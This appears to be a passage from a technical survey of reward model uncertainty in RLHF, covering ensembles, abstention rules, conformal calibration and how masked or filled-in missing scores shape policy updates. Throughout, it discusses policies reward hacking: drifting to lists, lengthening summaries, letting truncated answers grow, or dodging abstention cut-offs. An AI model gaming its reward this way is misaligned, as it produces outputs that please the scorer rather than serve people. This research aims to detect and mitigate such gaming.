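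The researchers next combined five models into an ensemble, varying either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed. The table shows results for ensembles that average their members' scores; *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also studies more cautious rules for combining scores. The researchers used a larger T5 reward model for evaluation, and win rates are against the policy before optimization.

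| Setting | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries, 3B: win rate | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Best of 32 replies, 3B: win rate | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Training on summaries, 3B, KL weight 0.01: reward | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Training on summaries, 770M, KL weight 0.01: reward | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Training on replies, 220M, KL weight 0.05: reward | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
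| Training on replies, 220M, KL weight 0.025: reward | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Using different pretraining seeds helped most when the reward models were small, and hardly at all for the largest models trained on summaries. In the last two rows, a weaker KL penalty lowered the true reward for all three, so the policy overoptimized even the most diverse ensemble. The table may also overstate the ensembles' performance, since the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons. A second evaluator, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen those comparisons, also rated ensembles above single models, but its results showed more reward hacking.

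### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the policies' outputs and found five habits that pretraining ensembles did not prevent. Policies trained to be helpful turned about half of their replies into lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, since making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error.

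The list format appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data, so the labels gave little direct reason to favour it. Yet policies trained on three of the five ensemble members drifted to lists, and so did the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Averaging the members' scores does not protect against an error that most of them make. Members trained with different seeds still share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of comparisons, and any of these could lead them to extrapolate in the same direction.

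Afrin and Shihab put this into a formula. Let member k's error be c + uₖ, where c is an error common to all K members and uₖ is its own independent error. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / K,

expected disagreement = ((K − 1) / K) · Var(u).

Disagreement here is the average squared deviation from the members' mean, so the common error c cancels out. If the common error and each member's individual error have variance 1, going from 5 members to 100 reduces the variance of the average error only from 1.2 to 1.01. With 5 members, individual errors contribute only 0.2 of that variance, and adding members does not reduce the common error.

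We can also express this as the number of independent members that would do equally well, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between members' errors. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for a panel of four judges. That implies a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would do only as well as 1.8 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error the whole panel shares.

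Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside information or further assumptions, nothing computed from the members' scores can identify an error they all share. For example, if all five members give a response 4 points, its quality may be 4, or it may be 1 with every member scoring it 3 points too high, and the scores are the same in both cases.

Optimization then favours responses that this error overrates. In their model, picking the highest-scoring of n responses overstates quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from a constant offset for the prompt, where v bounds the variance of the average error. For 32 responses, the bound is 2.6√v. In a test on 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each, averaging five judges cut the overstatement by 0.107 compared with single judges, but raised the share of correct answers chosen by only 2.8 percentage points. This result fits the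 theory but is weak evidence about quality, because the policy solved just 3% of problems per attempt.

### Models that output a distribution

Ensembles measure missing knowledge and say little about how much labellers disagree. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, tried to measure both. Their model, URM, predicts ratings for attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each attribute it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training on a human rating R minimizes

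log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

If the ratings of similar responses are split evenly between 2 and 4, the best fit is μ = 3 and s = 1, and s stays at 1 as more ratings with the same split are added. So s measures the scatter in the ratings. To measure missing knowledge, Lou and colleagues trained three URMs with different seeds, an ensemble they call URME, and took the largest gap between any two of their scores.

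The meaning of s depends on the loss. In another version, Lou and colleagues drew a score at random from the predicted distribution and penalized its squared error. On average, that penalty equals (μ − R)² + s², so training shrinks s on every input, however much the labellers disagreed. This version scored higher on RewardBench (92.9 against 91.7), a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, but its s no longer measured the scatter in the labels.

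Even with the right loss, the two signals did not separate cleanly. The unfamiliar inputs were multiplication problems, chosen because language models were known to be bad at them. The gap between URMs grew on these problems, as it should, but so did each URM's own s. The three problems printed in the paper all come with the correct product, which gives labellers little to disagree about. More probably, s grew because it is itself the output of a network, and is as unreliable on unfamiliar inputs as the mean is.

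Discarding uncertain scores still helped in policy training. When URM ranked the policy's responses to make new training pairs, training on all the pairs made the policy much worse, while training on the half with the lowest uncertainty worked better than using a reward model matched to the starting policy. With PPO, the trained policy won 60.2% of comparisons with its starting point when uncertainty was ignored. It won more when responses above an uncertainty threshold were penalized, and the loosest of three thresholds worked best. Both experiments used URM's own variance, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit came from measuring scatter in the ratings or missing knowledge. For abstention on unfamiliar inputs, the gap between members is the safer choice, since s also rises on contested questions.

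### Disagreement and distance on the same data

*RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating uncertainty: multiple heads, LoRA ensembles, a Bayesian last layer, and dropout, which reruns one model with random parts of its embedding switched off. It trained all of them on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Its main metric rewards a method for being confident when it picks the right response and penalizes it for being confident when it picks the wrong one. A method counts as confident when the two responses' score intervals do not overlap.

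In *RewardUQ*, the Bayesian last layer, which works like a distance measure, did best in most settings but did worse than using several heads when both were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both the last layer and the heads rely on a frozen embedding, and they did well when the starting model was already a trained reward model. When it was a general-purpose language model, LoRA and dropout did better because they also adjust the network that produces the embedding. *RewardUQ* did not train policies, so its results apply to fixed test questions, not to responses that a policy has found by optimization.

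In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured both distance from the reward models' training data and disagreement among the reward models on a policy's own responses. They used three reward models to score answers to maths problems from three versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy, which differed in how tightly they were held to a reference model. The tighter versions gave responses closer to the centre of the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed more about them. The average spread rose from 1.80 for the loosest version to 2.03 and 2.09 for the tighter two. A distance detector and an ensemble would therefore have ranked the three policies' uncertainty in opposite orders.

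This is weak evidence, because three conditions fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Distance from a single centre can also miss inputs that lie in gaps between clusters. The loss that Sahoo and colleagues give for their reward models has no term to fix the zero point of each member's scores, so some of the spread between members may come from arbitrary offsets. The result does show that the two signals need not rise and fall together.

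The failures described so far suggest that disagreement and distance catch different problems. Disagreement is good at catching a response that exploits one member's quirk, such as an off-topic reply in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues that one reward model scored highly and the others did not. It can also flag a response that looks ordinary by Mahalanobis distance but has a trait that no comparison tested. Distance is more likely to help when all members extrapolate alike. For example, a policy that writes half its replies as lists has moved well away from data in which 8% were lists, even if all the reward models agree on the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that represent this shift explicitly, though they did not test one. InfoRM's results also suggest that distance can help, since exploitative responses stood out in its compressed representation.

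Neither embedding distance nor disagreement among heads on a shared backbone can distinguish a secure program from an insecure one with the same embedding, though separately pretrained reward models might. Distance and disagreement also miss mistakes that labellers make consistently.

Catching those errors requires a judgment from outside the ensemble, and another learned judge may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems, where answers can be checked, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a developer would most need the judges.

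## When declining to score beats giving a score

To turn distance or disagreement into an abstention, a developer has to pick a cut-off. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong score does compared with a missing one.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow solved this problem in 1970 for classifiers that may refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper whenever

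1 − p > c, which means p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, a judge that compares two responses should decline when its chance of being right is below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the judge only needs to determine whether this probability is above or below the cut-off, not its exact value. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 0.8 corresponds to a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, so a reward model following the rule would not rank two responses whose scores differ by less than that.

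Consider 100 comparisons. The judge has a 0.95 chance of being right on 50 of them, 0.75 on 30 and 0.55 on 20.

| Cut-off | Answer rate | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19 | 19% | 19 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 10 | 12.5% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 12.5 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0 | – | 20 |

A stricter cut-off lowers both the error rate and the answer rate. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured this trade-off for LLM judges that picked the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 alone judged every pair and agreed with people on 77.8% of them. The researchers then put two cheaper judges in front of it. Each judge passed a pair to the next if it was not confident enough, and the system abstained if GPT-4 was not confident either. This chain reached 80.2% agreement at an answer rate of 77.6%, and 85.2% agreement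 at an answer rate of 60.9%.

A developer could instead train the model itself to abstain. For language models that answer questions, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that most of the apparent advantage of such training comes from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. A separate cut-off is also easier to change, because that requires no retraining.

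### Overconfidence defeats the rule

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability of being right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows this probability exactly in practice. Suppose a reward model reports 0.85 on a group of unfamiliar comparisons but is right on 66% of them, roughly the gap that LeVine and colleagues found on translated responses. Since 0.85 is above the 0.8 cut-off, the model answers, with an expected loss of 0.34 per comparison, whereas the loss from abstaining would have been 0.20. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would make the model abstain on these comparisons, but also on familiar ones where 0.85 is accurate and the expected loss from answering is only 0.15.

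People also tend to disagree more on questions where a judge has low confidence. In the study by Jung and colleagues, people agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on pairs that the judges declined and 90.2% on pairs that they answered. Abstaining when confidence is low therefore suits an evaluator meant to match the majority opinion. For catching unfamiliar responses, it makes more sense to base the cut-off on distance from the training data or disagreement between models, and to use labels to measure how quickly accuracy falls as that distance or disagreement rises.

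### Setting the cut-off on held-out labels

Jung and colleagues set their cut-offs with 500 human-labelled comparisons. They start with a very strict cut-off and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons it would answer. From this count they compute an upper confidence limit on the true rate of disagreement. They then loosen the cut-off step by step and stop before the limit exceeds the target.

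The confidence limit matters because a small sample can look good by luck. With a target of at most 10% disagreement and a 10% risk of missing it, 5 disagreements in 100 answered comparisons are few enough to pass, but 6 are too many. Even with no disagreements, passing requires at least 22 answered comparisons.

They tested the procedure on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90% agreement. Accepting GPT-4's judgments only when its confidence was at least 0.9 met the target in 42% of runs. Choosing the threshold from the observed disagreement, without a statistical confidence bound, met it in 47.5%. The full procedure, applied to the chain of judges, met it in 90.8% of runs and answered 55.7% of comparisons. The same method works with distance or disagreement in place of confidence, provided errors tend to become more common as the measure rises.

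Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee for numerical scores. The developer takes n held-out responses with known true rewards, computes the reward model's absolute error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. If the model gives a new response a score of r, the true reward lies between r − q and r + q with probability at least 1 − δ.

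With n = 99 and δ = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new response comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument requires the 100 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, but it doesn't require the errors to follow any particular distribution.

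The resulting interval coverage is an average over all responses. If 5% of responses are unfamiliar, the intervals can miss the true value on all of them and still reach 90% coverage by containing it on 94.7% of the rest.

A developer can calibrate a distance cut-off in the same way, using only familiar responses and no labels. If the developer uses 999 familiar responses and sets the cut-off at the 990th smallest distance, a new familiar response has at most a 1% chance of triggering an abstention. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many bad scores the cut-off will catch.

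### Policy training breaks the guarantee

Suppose that 98% of a policy's responses are ordinary and the reward model scores 91% of these correctly. The other 2% have an unusual format, and the reward model scores 40% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If training raises the share of the unusual format to 40%, accuracy drops to 71%, although the reward model has not changed.

*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this kind of change feedback covariate shift. Earlier data influence which inputs come next, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Policy training is a hard case because an optimizer searching for high scores comes close to choosing inputs adversarially after seeing the calibration data, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*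 (2026) excludes inputs chosen that way.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss of interval coverage by the total variation distance between the old and new data, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. By a standard inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). Intervals with 90% coverage therefore keep at least 80% at a KL divergence of 0.02. At a divergence of 2, the bound no longer guarantees any coverage, and a 200-token response reaches that divergence with an average of only 0.01 per token.

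A judge's calibration can still hold without a guarantee. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge on answers from four other models, then kept it frozen while a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on its rewards. Over 25,600 sampled answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. Jung and colleagues also calibrated their judges on some chatbots and tested them on others, and the judges met their target in more than 90% of runs. However, nobody had trained those chatbots against the judges, and the reward experiment used a small policy and questions with known answers. Neither experiment tested long optimization on open-ended tasks.

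### What recalibration can restore

New labels on the current policy's responses restore the guarantee for that policy. Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrate at regular checkpoints to decide how many answers to sample for each problem. A program checks the answers, so labeling takes little effort, but open-ended responses need new human judgments for each recalibration. These judgments must be separate from any labels used to develop the reward model, because reusing the same data breaks exchangeability, as *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) explains.

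The policy keeps changing between recalibrations. Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage You Can Steer*, measured the effect in a search for small image-recognition networks. A policy trained by reinforcement learning proposes designs, and a filter discards any design whose optimistic upper bound on reward is too low. The bound was meant to be at or above the true reward for 90% of designs. On one of three network families, it was for 81.3% of designs when the filter was calibrated once, and for 93.9% when the filter was recalibrated after every 50 evaluations. Although the recalibrated filter exceeded the 90% target on average, it discarded the best design in every run on that family.

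An online method achieved 90.0%. After each evaluation it changes the margin a that it adds to the predicted reward:

a ← a + 0.05 · (miss − 0.1),

where miss is 1 if the true reward exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. The margin grows by 0.045 after a miss and shrinks by 0.005 after a success, so it settles where one evaluation in ten is a miss. This works for any sequence of designs, but only on average. In a version of the search that built networks layer by layer, the method was off by 17.5 percentage points on networks with 14 to 20 layers, which the policy rarely proposed.

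The online method also needs the true reward after each evaluation, which for a reward model would mean a steady supply of human labels. It never observes the reward of a discarded design. Abstention creates the same gap, because labels on the responses that a reward model scores can't be used to tell whether the ones it declined to score were good.

Reweighting old labels is cheaper than collecting new ones. This method gives more weight to calibration responses that the current policy is more likely to produce than the old policy was. As *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains, this requires the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Developers can compute this ratio for a language model, but if the old policy never produced a certain kind of response, there are no labels of that kind to reweight.

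*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) restrains the policy instead. It uses data from a safe policy π₀ to choose a cap on the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), and enforces the cap by rejecting some samples from the new policy π. This restores a guarantee for finite samples, but rules out any response the safe policy would never give.

### A learner that abstains far from its data

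Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* (AISTATS 2026) that caution far from the data can be necessary. In each of T rounds, their learner sees an input x in n dimensions and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The learner sees a noisy reward only when it commits. Committing is beneficial at the origin, so distance from the origin measures unfamiliarity.

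Regret is the reward lost compared with making the better choice every time. If the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The cautious learner abstains on inputs farther out than about ln T. Inside that radius, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show that committing there is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its expected regret is at most of the order of

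(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the radius, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. But caution has limits. If every input lies at distance T, no learner can guarantee this.

Policy training violates most of these assumptions. The inputs come from a policy that reacts to the scores, and giving a score does not reveal the true reward. The learner must also know L and the noise level in advance. With n = 128, the exponent of T is 0.992, and the logarithms make the bound useless at any realistic T. Perhaps most importantly, the analysis gives abstaining a known value of 0, but reward scores have no natural zero.

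The asymmetry in the argument does apply to policy optimization. Abstaining on an unfamiliar input loses at most 1, while scoring it can lose far more. A single wrong reward rarely does that much damage, because clipping and small steps limit each policy update, but the same error repeated over thousands of updates might.

### When a missing score is better than a poor one

A wrong score moves the policy in the wrong direction, while an abstention adds no false judgment. The developer can also read the declined responses and, if the budget allows, buy labels for them. A change in the abstention rate puts a lower bound on how much the responses have shifted during training. If a cut-off that flagged 1% of responses before training now flags 15%, the total variation distance between the old and new response distributions is at least 0.14.

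The main drawback of abstaining is that it discards information. A verdict that is right 66% of the time is still better than a coin toss. If the errors are independent, right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 32 percentage points, and the average update points in the right direction. Chow's rule penalizes each error separately and doesn't account for this averaging, so a c of 0.2 that suits single decisions may be too low for training.

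Averaging does not help if the reward model is consistently right about two-thirds of kinds of response and consistently wrong about the rest. Training then pushes the policy the wrong way on every response of the kinds it gets wrong. The capital-city errors that Yue and Vance traced, and the list habit that whole ensembles shared, look more like this kind of systematic error. That favours abstaining on unfamiliar responses, though nobody has measured how often errors on those responses are systematic in general.

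Abstention can also reject good new behaviour, as the discarded network design shows. In principle, a developer could set a higher abstention cost for promising responses, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost c(x) that varies with the input. But someone would have to identify the promising unfamiliar responses, which the reward model could not do.

Finally, the policy may learn to cross the cut-off in either direction. It may make bad responses look familiar enough to be scored or, if an abstention brings more reward than a low score, make them look unfamiliar enough that the reward model abstains.

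### A score with an error bar

A reward model could instead report an interval with every score, and the optimizer could use the interval to set the score's weight. This keeps more information than abstaining, because a developer can convert intervals into abstentions by discarding any score whose interval is too wide, but can't recover the intervals from abstentions.

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, compute the advantage of response i in a group of G as

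Aᵢ = (1/G) · Σⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ) · λ / (hᵢ + hⱼ + λ),

where c is the midpoint of a response's interval, h is half its width and λ is a constant. Comparisons that involve wide intervals count for less. In their illustration, three responses have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first is the most uncertain. Using midpoints alone, the second response has an advantage of −0.007. With the weights it has +0.0025, because its loss to the uncertain leader counts for less than its win over the third response. In this example the second response was in fact the best.

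The method also worked well for training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 1,024 labelled maths problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from a broad multi-subject test. The policy averaged 56.6% on tests outside maths, compared with 52.9% for the best competing method and 57.8% for training with all the labels. In a toy task where the true rewards were known, the method's nominal 90% intervals contained the true reward about 93% of the time.

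These intervals use reweighted calibration labels, so they are valid only where such labels exist and only if the judge's assessments still relate to true quality as before. Where there are no data, a narrow interval is worse than an abstention, because the optimizer will use an unreliable score as if it were reliable. Abstention is less demanding because the detector only has to put unfamiliar responses beyond the cut-off, without estimating how wrong their scores are.

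When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the only safe interval for a response about which nothing is known is the full range. This is effectively an abstention, but the formula still treats it as a score of 0.5. With λ = 1, a comparison between this response and one whose half-width is 0.1 keeps 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of its full weight. Training then makes the unknown response less likely if the rest of its group scores around 0.8, and more likely if the rest scores around 0.2.

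## What the policy update does with a missing score

When a reward model abstains on a response, the optimizer still needs an advantage for it. A developer can supply a number, called a fill-in value, or mask the response, which means leaving it out of the reward part of the update. Either choice affects how likely the policy is to give that response again and changes the updates for responses that did get scores.

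### Zero, the minimum and the average

Suppose a policy has four possible responses to a prompt, A to D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The reward model scores A at 1 and both B and C at 0, and it abstains on D. The baseline is the average score under the policy.

If the developer fills in 0 for D, the baseline is 0.4 and D's advantage is −0.4, the same as for B and C, which the reward model scored as poor. Lowering the three real scores by 2, to −1, −2 and −2, changes no preference, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. But the baseline falls to −1.2, which raises D's advantage to +1.2, so training favours D over A, whose advantage is only +0.2.

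The effect of a zero therefore depends on where zero falls in the range of scores, and it can change during training. If the untrained policy's responses average 0, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a fill-in value of 0 is close to neutral at first and penalizes more as the policy's scores rise.

Filling in the lowest real score removes this dependence, so D's advantage is −0.4 with either set of scores. But the lowest score is never above the average, so this choice makes unfamiliar responses less likely whether they are good or bad. A developer may want such a penalty, but choosing its size directly makes more sense than basing it on the worst response in the group.

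The third option is to replace D's missing score with the probability-weighted average of the real scores, which is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. D's advantage is then 0, A's is +0.5, and B and C each get −0.5. Adding a constant to every real score leaves these advantages unchanged.

In GRPO, filling in a missing score with the group's average scales up the real advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group that contains each of the four responses once. The three real scores have a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Adding a fourth score at the mean lowers the standard deviation to 0.41, which raises A's advantage from 1.41 to 1.63. In general, if m of G scores are missing, filling in the average multiplies every real advantage by √(G/(G − m)). With six of eight missing, the advantages of the two scored responses double. But if many abstentions are a sign that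 the prompt is hard to judge, those responses should get less weight. Computing the standard deviation from real scores alone avoids the problem, as does not dividing by it at all. Dr. GRPO takes the second approach and is one of the variants covered by *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable verifiers.

### How far masking is neutral

Masking an unscored response removes it from the reward update, but its probability can still change, depending on the baseline and on how the policy represents probabilities.

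The simplest case is a softmax policy with one adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, for each response:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Raising zⱼ changes log πᵢ at a rate of δᵢⱼ − πⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If S is the set of scored responses, the average update to logit j is

gⱼ = Σ_{i∈S} πᵢAᵢ(δᵢⱼ − πⱼ).

For an unscored response, δᵢⱼ is always 0, which leaves gⱼ = −πⱼ · Σ_{i∈S} πᵢAᵢ. If the baseline is the average over scored responses only, their advantages average to zero, so the sum is zero and the unscored logit gets no gradient. For a scored response, gⱼ is then πⱼAⱼ. In the example, the logits of A, B and C change by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 per unit of learning rate, and D's doesn't change.

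D's probability still changes, because all four logits enter the denominator. Its log-probability changes at the rate

g_D − Σᵢ πᵢgᵢ = −Σ_{i∈S} πᵢ²Aᵢ = −(0.08 − 0.02 − 0.02) = −0.04.

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers D's probability by about 0.4%, from 0.2 to 0.1992. The same would happen to a response with an exactly average score, so the decrease comes from the softmax step, not the abstention.

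The drift can be positive or negative. It is negative here because the most common response is also the best one. If A and B scored 0 and C scored 1, D's log-probability would rise at a rate of 0.02. So on prompts that the policy usually gets wrong, masking can make unscored responses more likely.

A natural-gradient step removes this drift. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the logits alters the distribution. For a softmax policy, the matrix is F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. If unscored responses are given an advantage of 0, so that Σᵢ πᵢAᵢ = 0, then multiplying F by the vector of advantages gives the gradient g. The natural-gradient step therefore changes each logit by Aᵢ, and D's log-probability changes by A_D − Σᵢ πᵢAᵢ = 0. This holds for small steps, but a large step still lowers D's probability slightly.

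A common alternative masks the response but keeps its fill-in value in the baseline. The table compares how fast D's log-probability changes under ordinary gradient steps.

| Treatment of D | D's advantage | Rate of change | Rate after lowering real scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in zero | −0.4 | −0.128 | +0.224 |
| Fill in the minimum | −0.4 | −0.128 | −0.128 |
| Fill in the average | 0 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
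| Mask, baseline from real scores | none | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| Mask, but keep a zero in the baseline | none | −0.058 | +0.013 |

In the last row, D has no advantage of its own, but the zero used as its score still shifts the advantages of A, B and C. Those three advantages no longer average to zero, so the update moves D's logit. Whether the logit rises or falls again depends on the zero point.

### Shared parameters and the KL penalty

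A language model has no separate logit for each response. All responses depend on the same weights, so an update on response i changes the log-probability of response j by approximately

η · Aᵢ · ⟨∇ log πᵢ, ∇ log πⱼ⟩,

where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A masked response therefore moves along with scored responses whose gradients resemble its own. If it opens in the same way as a highly scored answer, for example, training on that answer also makes its first words more likely.

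Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found in *Honesty Is a Race* that this coupling can be strong. They trained two code models to call a program correct or buggy. The reward was a fixed amount for "correct", without checking, and a larger amount for "buggy" if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When the expected reward for "buggy" on buggy programs was twice the reward for "correct", the models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times as large, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Updates on buggy programs had changed the models' answers on correct ones, even though the reward on correct programs favored answering "correct". A masked response contributes no update that could counter such an effect.

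The KL penalty can still supply a training signal when the score is missing. It compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference policy's, so it needs no score. If the reference policy gave response D a probability of 0.05 and the current policy gives it 0.2, the log ratio is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether or not the reward model abstains. Keeping the penalty on masked responses is compatible with treating abstention neutrally, because the penalty would also apply if the reward model had scored them.

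Dropping the KL penalty along with the missing score would remove its restraint on the policy where the reward model can't judge. This can happen by accident when the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, as in the InstructGPT recipe, and then discards the combined reward because the score is missing. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) remove some episodes from both the reward and the KL terms, but those episodes were spoiled by faults in the serving system, which need not reflect anything the policy did.

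Pu and colleagues' code averages the loss over only the tokens in the episodes that remain after masking. If the average also counted masked tokens, every abstention would shrink the step for the scored responses, and long masked responses would shrink it most.

### A neutral update can still be biased

If D's true score is 1, the same as A's, the baseline computed from all four true scores would be 0.6 and D's advantage would be +0.4. If D's true score is 0, its advantage should be −0.4. Masking gives the same update in both cases, and that update matches the one from the true scores only if D's true score is 0.5, the average of the scored responses. An unbiased treatment requires either that unscored responses are, on average, as good as scored ones, or a correction for the difference.

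With the baseline taken over scored responses, the masked update follows the gradient of

E[r(x, y) | the reward model scores y],

multiplied by the probability of getting a score. The policy can raise this average by giving better answers. It can also raise it if bad answers move out of the scored region, because those answers then stop counting.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study rewards that are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of observing a reward depends on the reward itself. In one of their examples, an advertiser always sees when a customer buys nothing, but misses large purchases because the customer clicks the advertisement on a phone and pays on a computer. The average of the observed rewards is then too low for the advertisements that work best. Wei, Qu and Miao also warn that replacing missing rewards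 with large negative values can move an evaluation away from the true rewards.

Wei and colleagues assume that every combination of situation, action and reward has some chance of being observed. A reward model that never scores responses past a fixed cut-off for unfamiliarity breaks that assumption, so reweighting the existing scores cannot correct the bias. Their correction infers the missing reward from what happens next, which suits many-step tasks but not a single response that ends the episode. For single responses, a developer can correct the bias by having another judge score a random sample of those the reward model declined to score.

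### Masking truncated responses

The most extensive evidence on masking comes from training on maths and code. A program checks each final answer, but a length limit cuts off some responses before they reach one. Most implementations score these responses as wrong, in effect replacing the missing score with the minimum.

*DAPO* (2025), the training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that popularized masking, instead masks truncated responses so that a sound argument doesn't lose probability just for being long. With a 32-billion-parameter model, adding the mask to plain GRPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. But purely neutral treatment didn't work best, and the final recipe also penalizes length. The penalty grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480, and adding it raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

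The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives the closest test of how the choice of baseline matters. It describes training a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which cut off some 40% of responses at the start. When truncated responses score 0,

average score = P(response finishes) × accuracy of finished responses.

Without a mask, the share of truncated responses fell sharply over the first 100 steps, while the accuracy of finished responses dropped. When truncated responses were masked and left out of the baseline, the accuracy of finished responses rose, as intended. But the share of truncated responses also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell, which the report describes as a form of reward hacking.

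This fits the derivation above, in which the masked update raises the average among scored responses, and wrong answers that never finish don't lower that average. A third version masked truncated responses but kept their zeros in the baseline, and its results fell between those of the other two. When the developers later tested with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, all three versions were equally accurate. They chose to train without a mask because the resulting model reached its answers in fewer tokens.

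Later experiments found that the benefit of masking depends on why responses are truncated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, compared response-length limits on 8-billion-parameter models. Masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. At the higher limit, many truncated responses were repeating themselves and might never have ended, so masking mostly removed penalties that were warranted.

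Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tried to separate the two cases when training code models. Their method masks a random fraction of the truncated responses that aren't known to be wrong and whose last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before. Masking every truncated response made accuracy rise quickly and then drop, while accuracy with the selective mask was more stable and ended higher.

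Practice still varies. *ScienceIDE* (2026) and *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) both remove truncated episodes from the loss but keep their rewards in the group's baseline. As the table shows, this acts as a mild penalty or a mild bonus, depending on the reward kept.

A missing score is easier to handle when the response was truncated than when it was unfamiliar. Developers know why a truncated response has no score, and repeated text is an easily detected sign that the response was failing. Unfamiliar responses have no comparable sign, but developers could read a sample of the masked ones to see whether they are mostly good ideas or mostly junk.

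### How a fixed payoff attracts a policy

A fill-in value is also a reward that the policy can get by producing unfamiliar responses. The best evidence on how policies react to such rewards comes from training in which the policy itself abstains by outputting "I don't know" and receives a fixed reward for it.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave correct answers a reward of 1, wrong answers 0 and expressions of uncertainty a fixed amount in between. This fixed reward encourages abstention on hard prompts and discourages it on easy ones. Suppose it is 0.5 and one response in a group of eight expresses uncertainty. If one of the other seven is right, the group's mean reward is 0.19 and the uncertain response has an advantage of +0.31 before scaling. If six are right, the mean is 0.81 and the advantage is −0.31.

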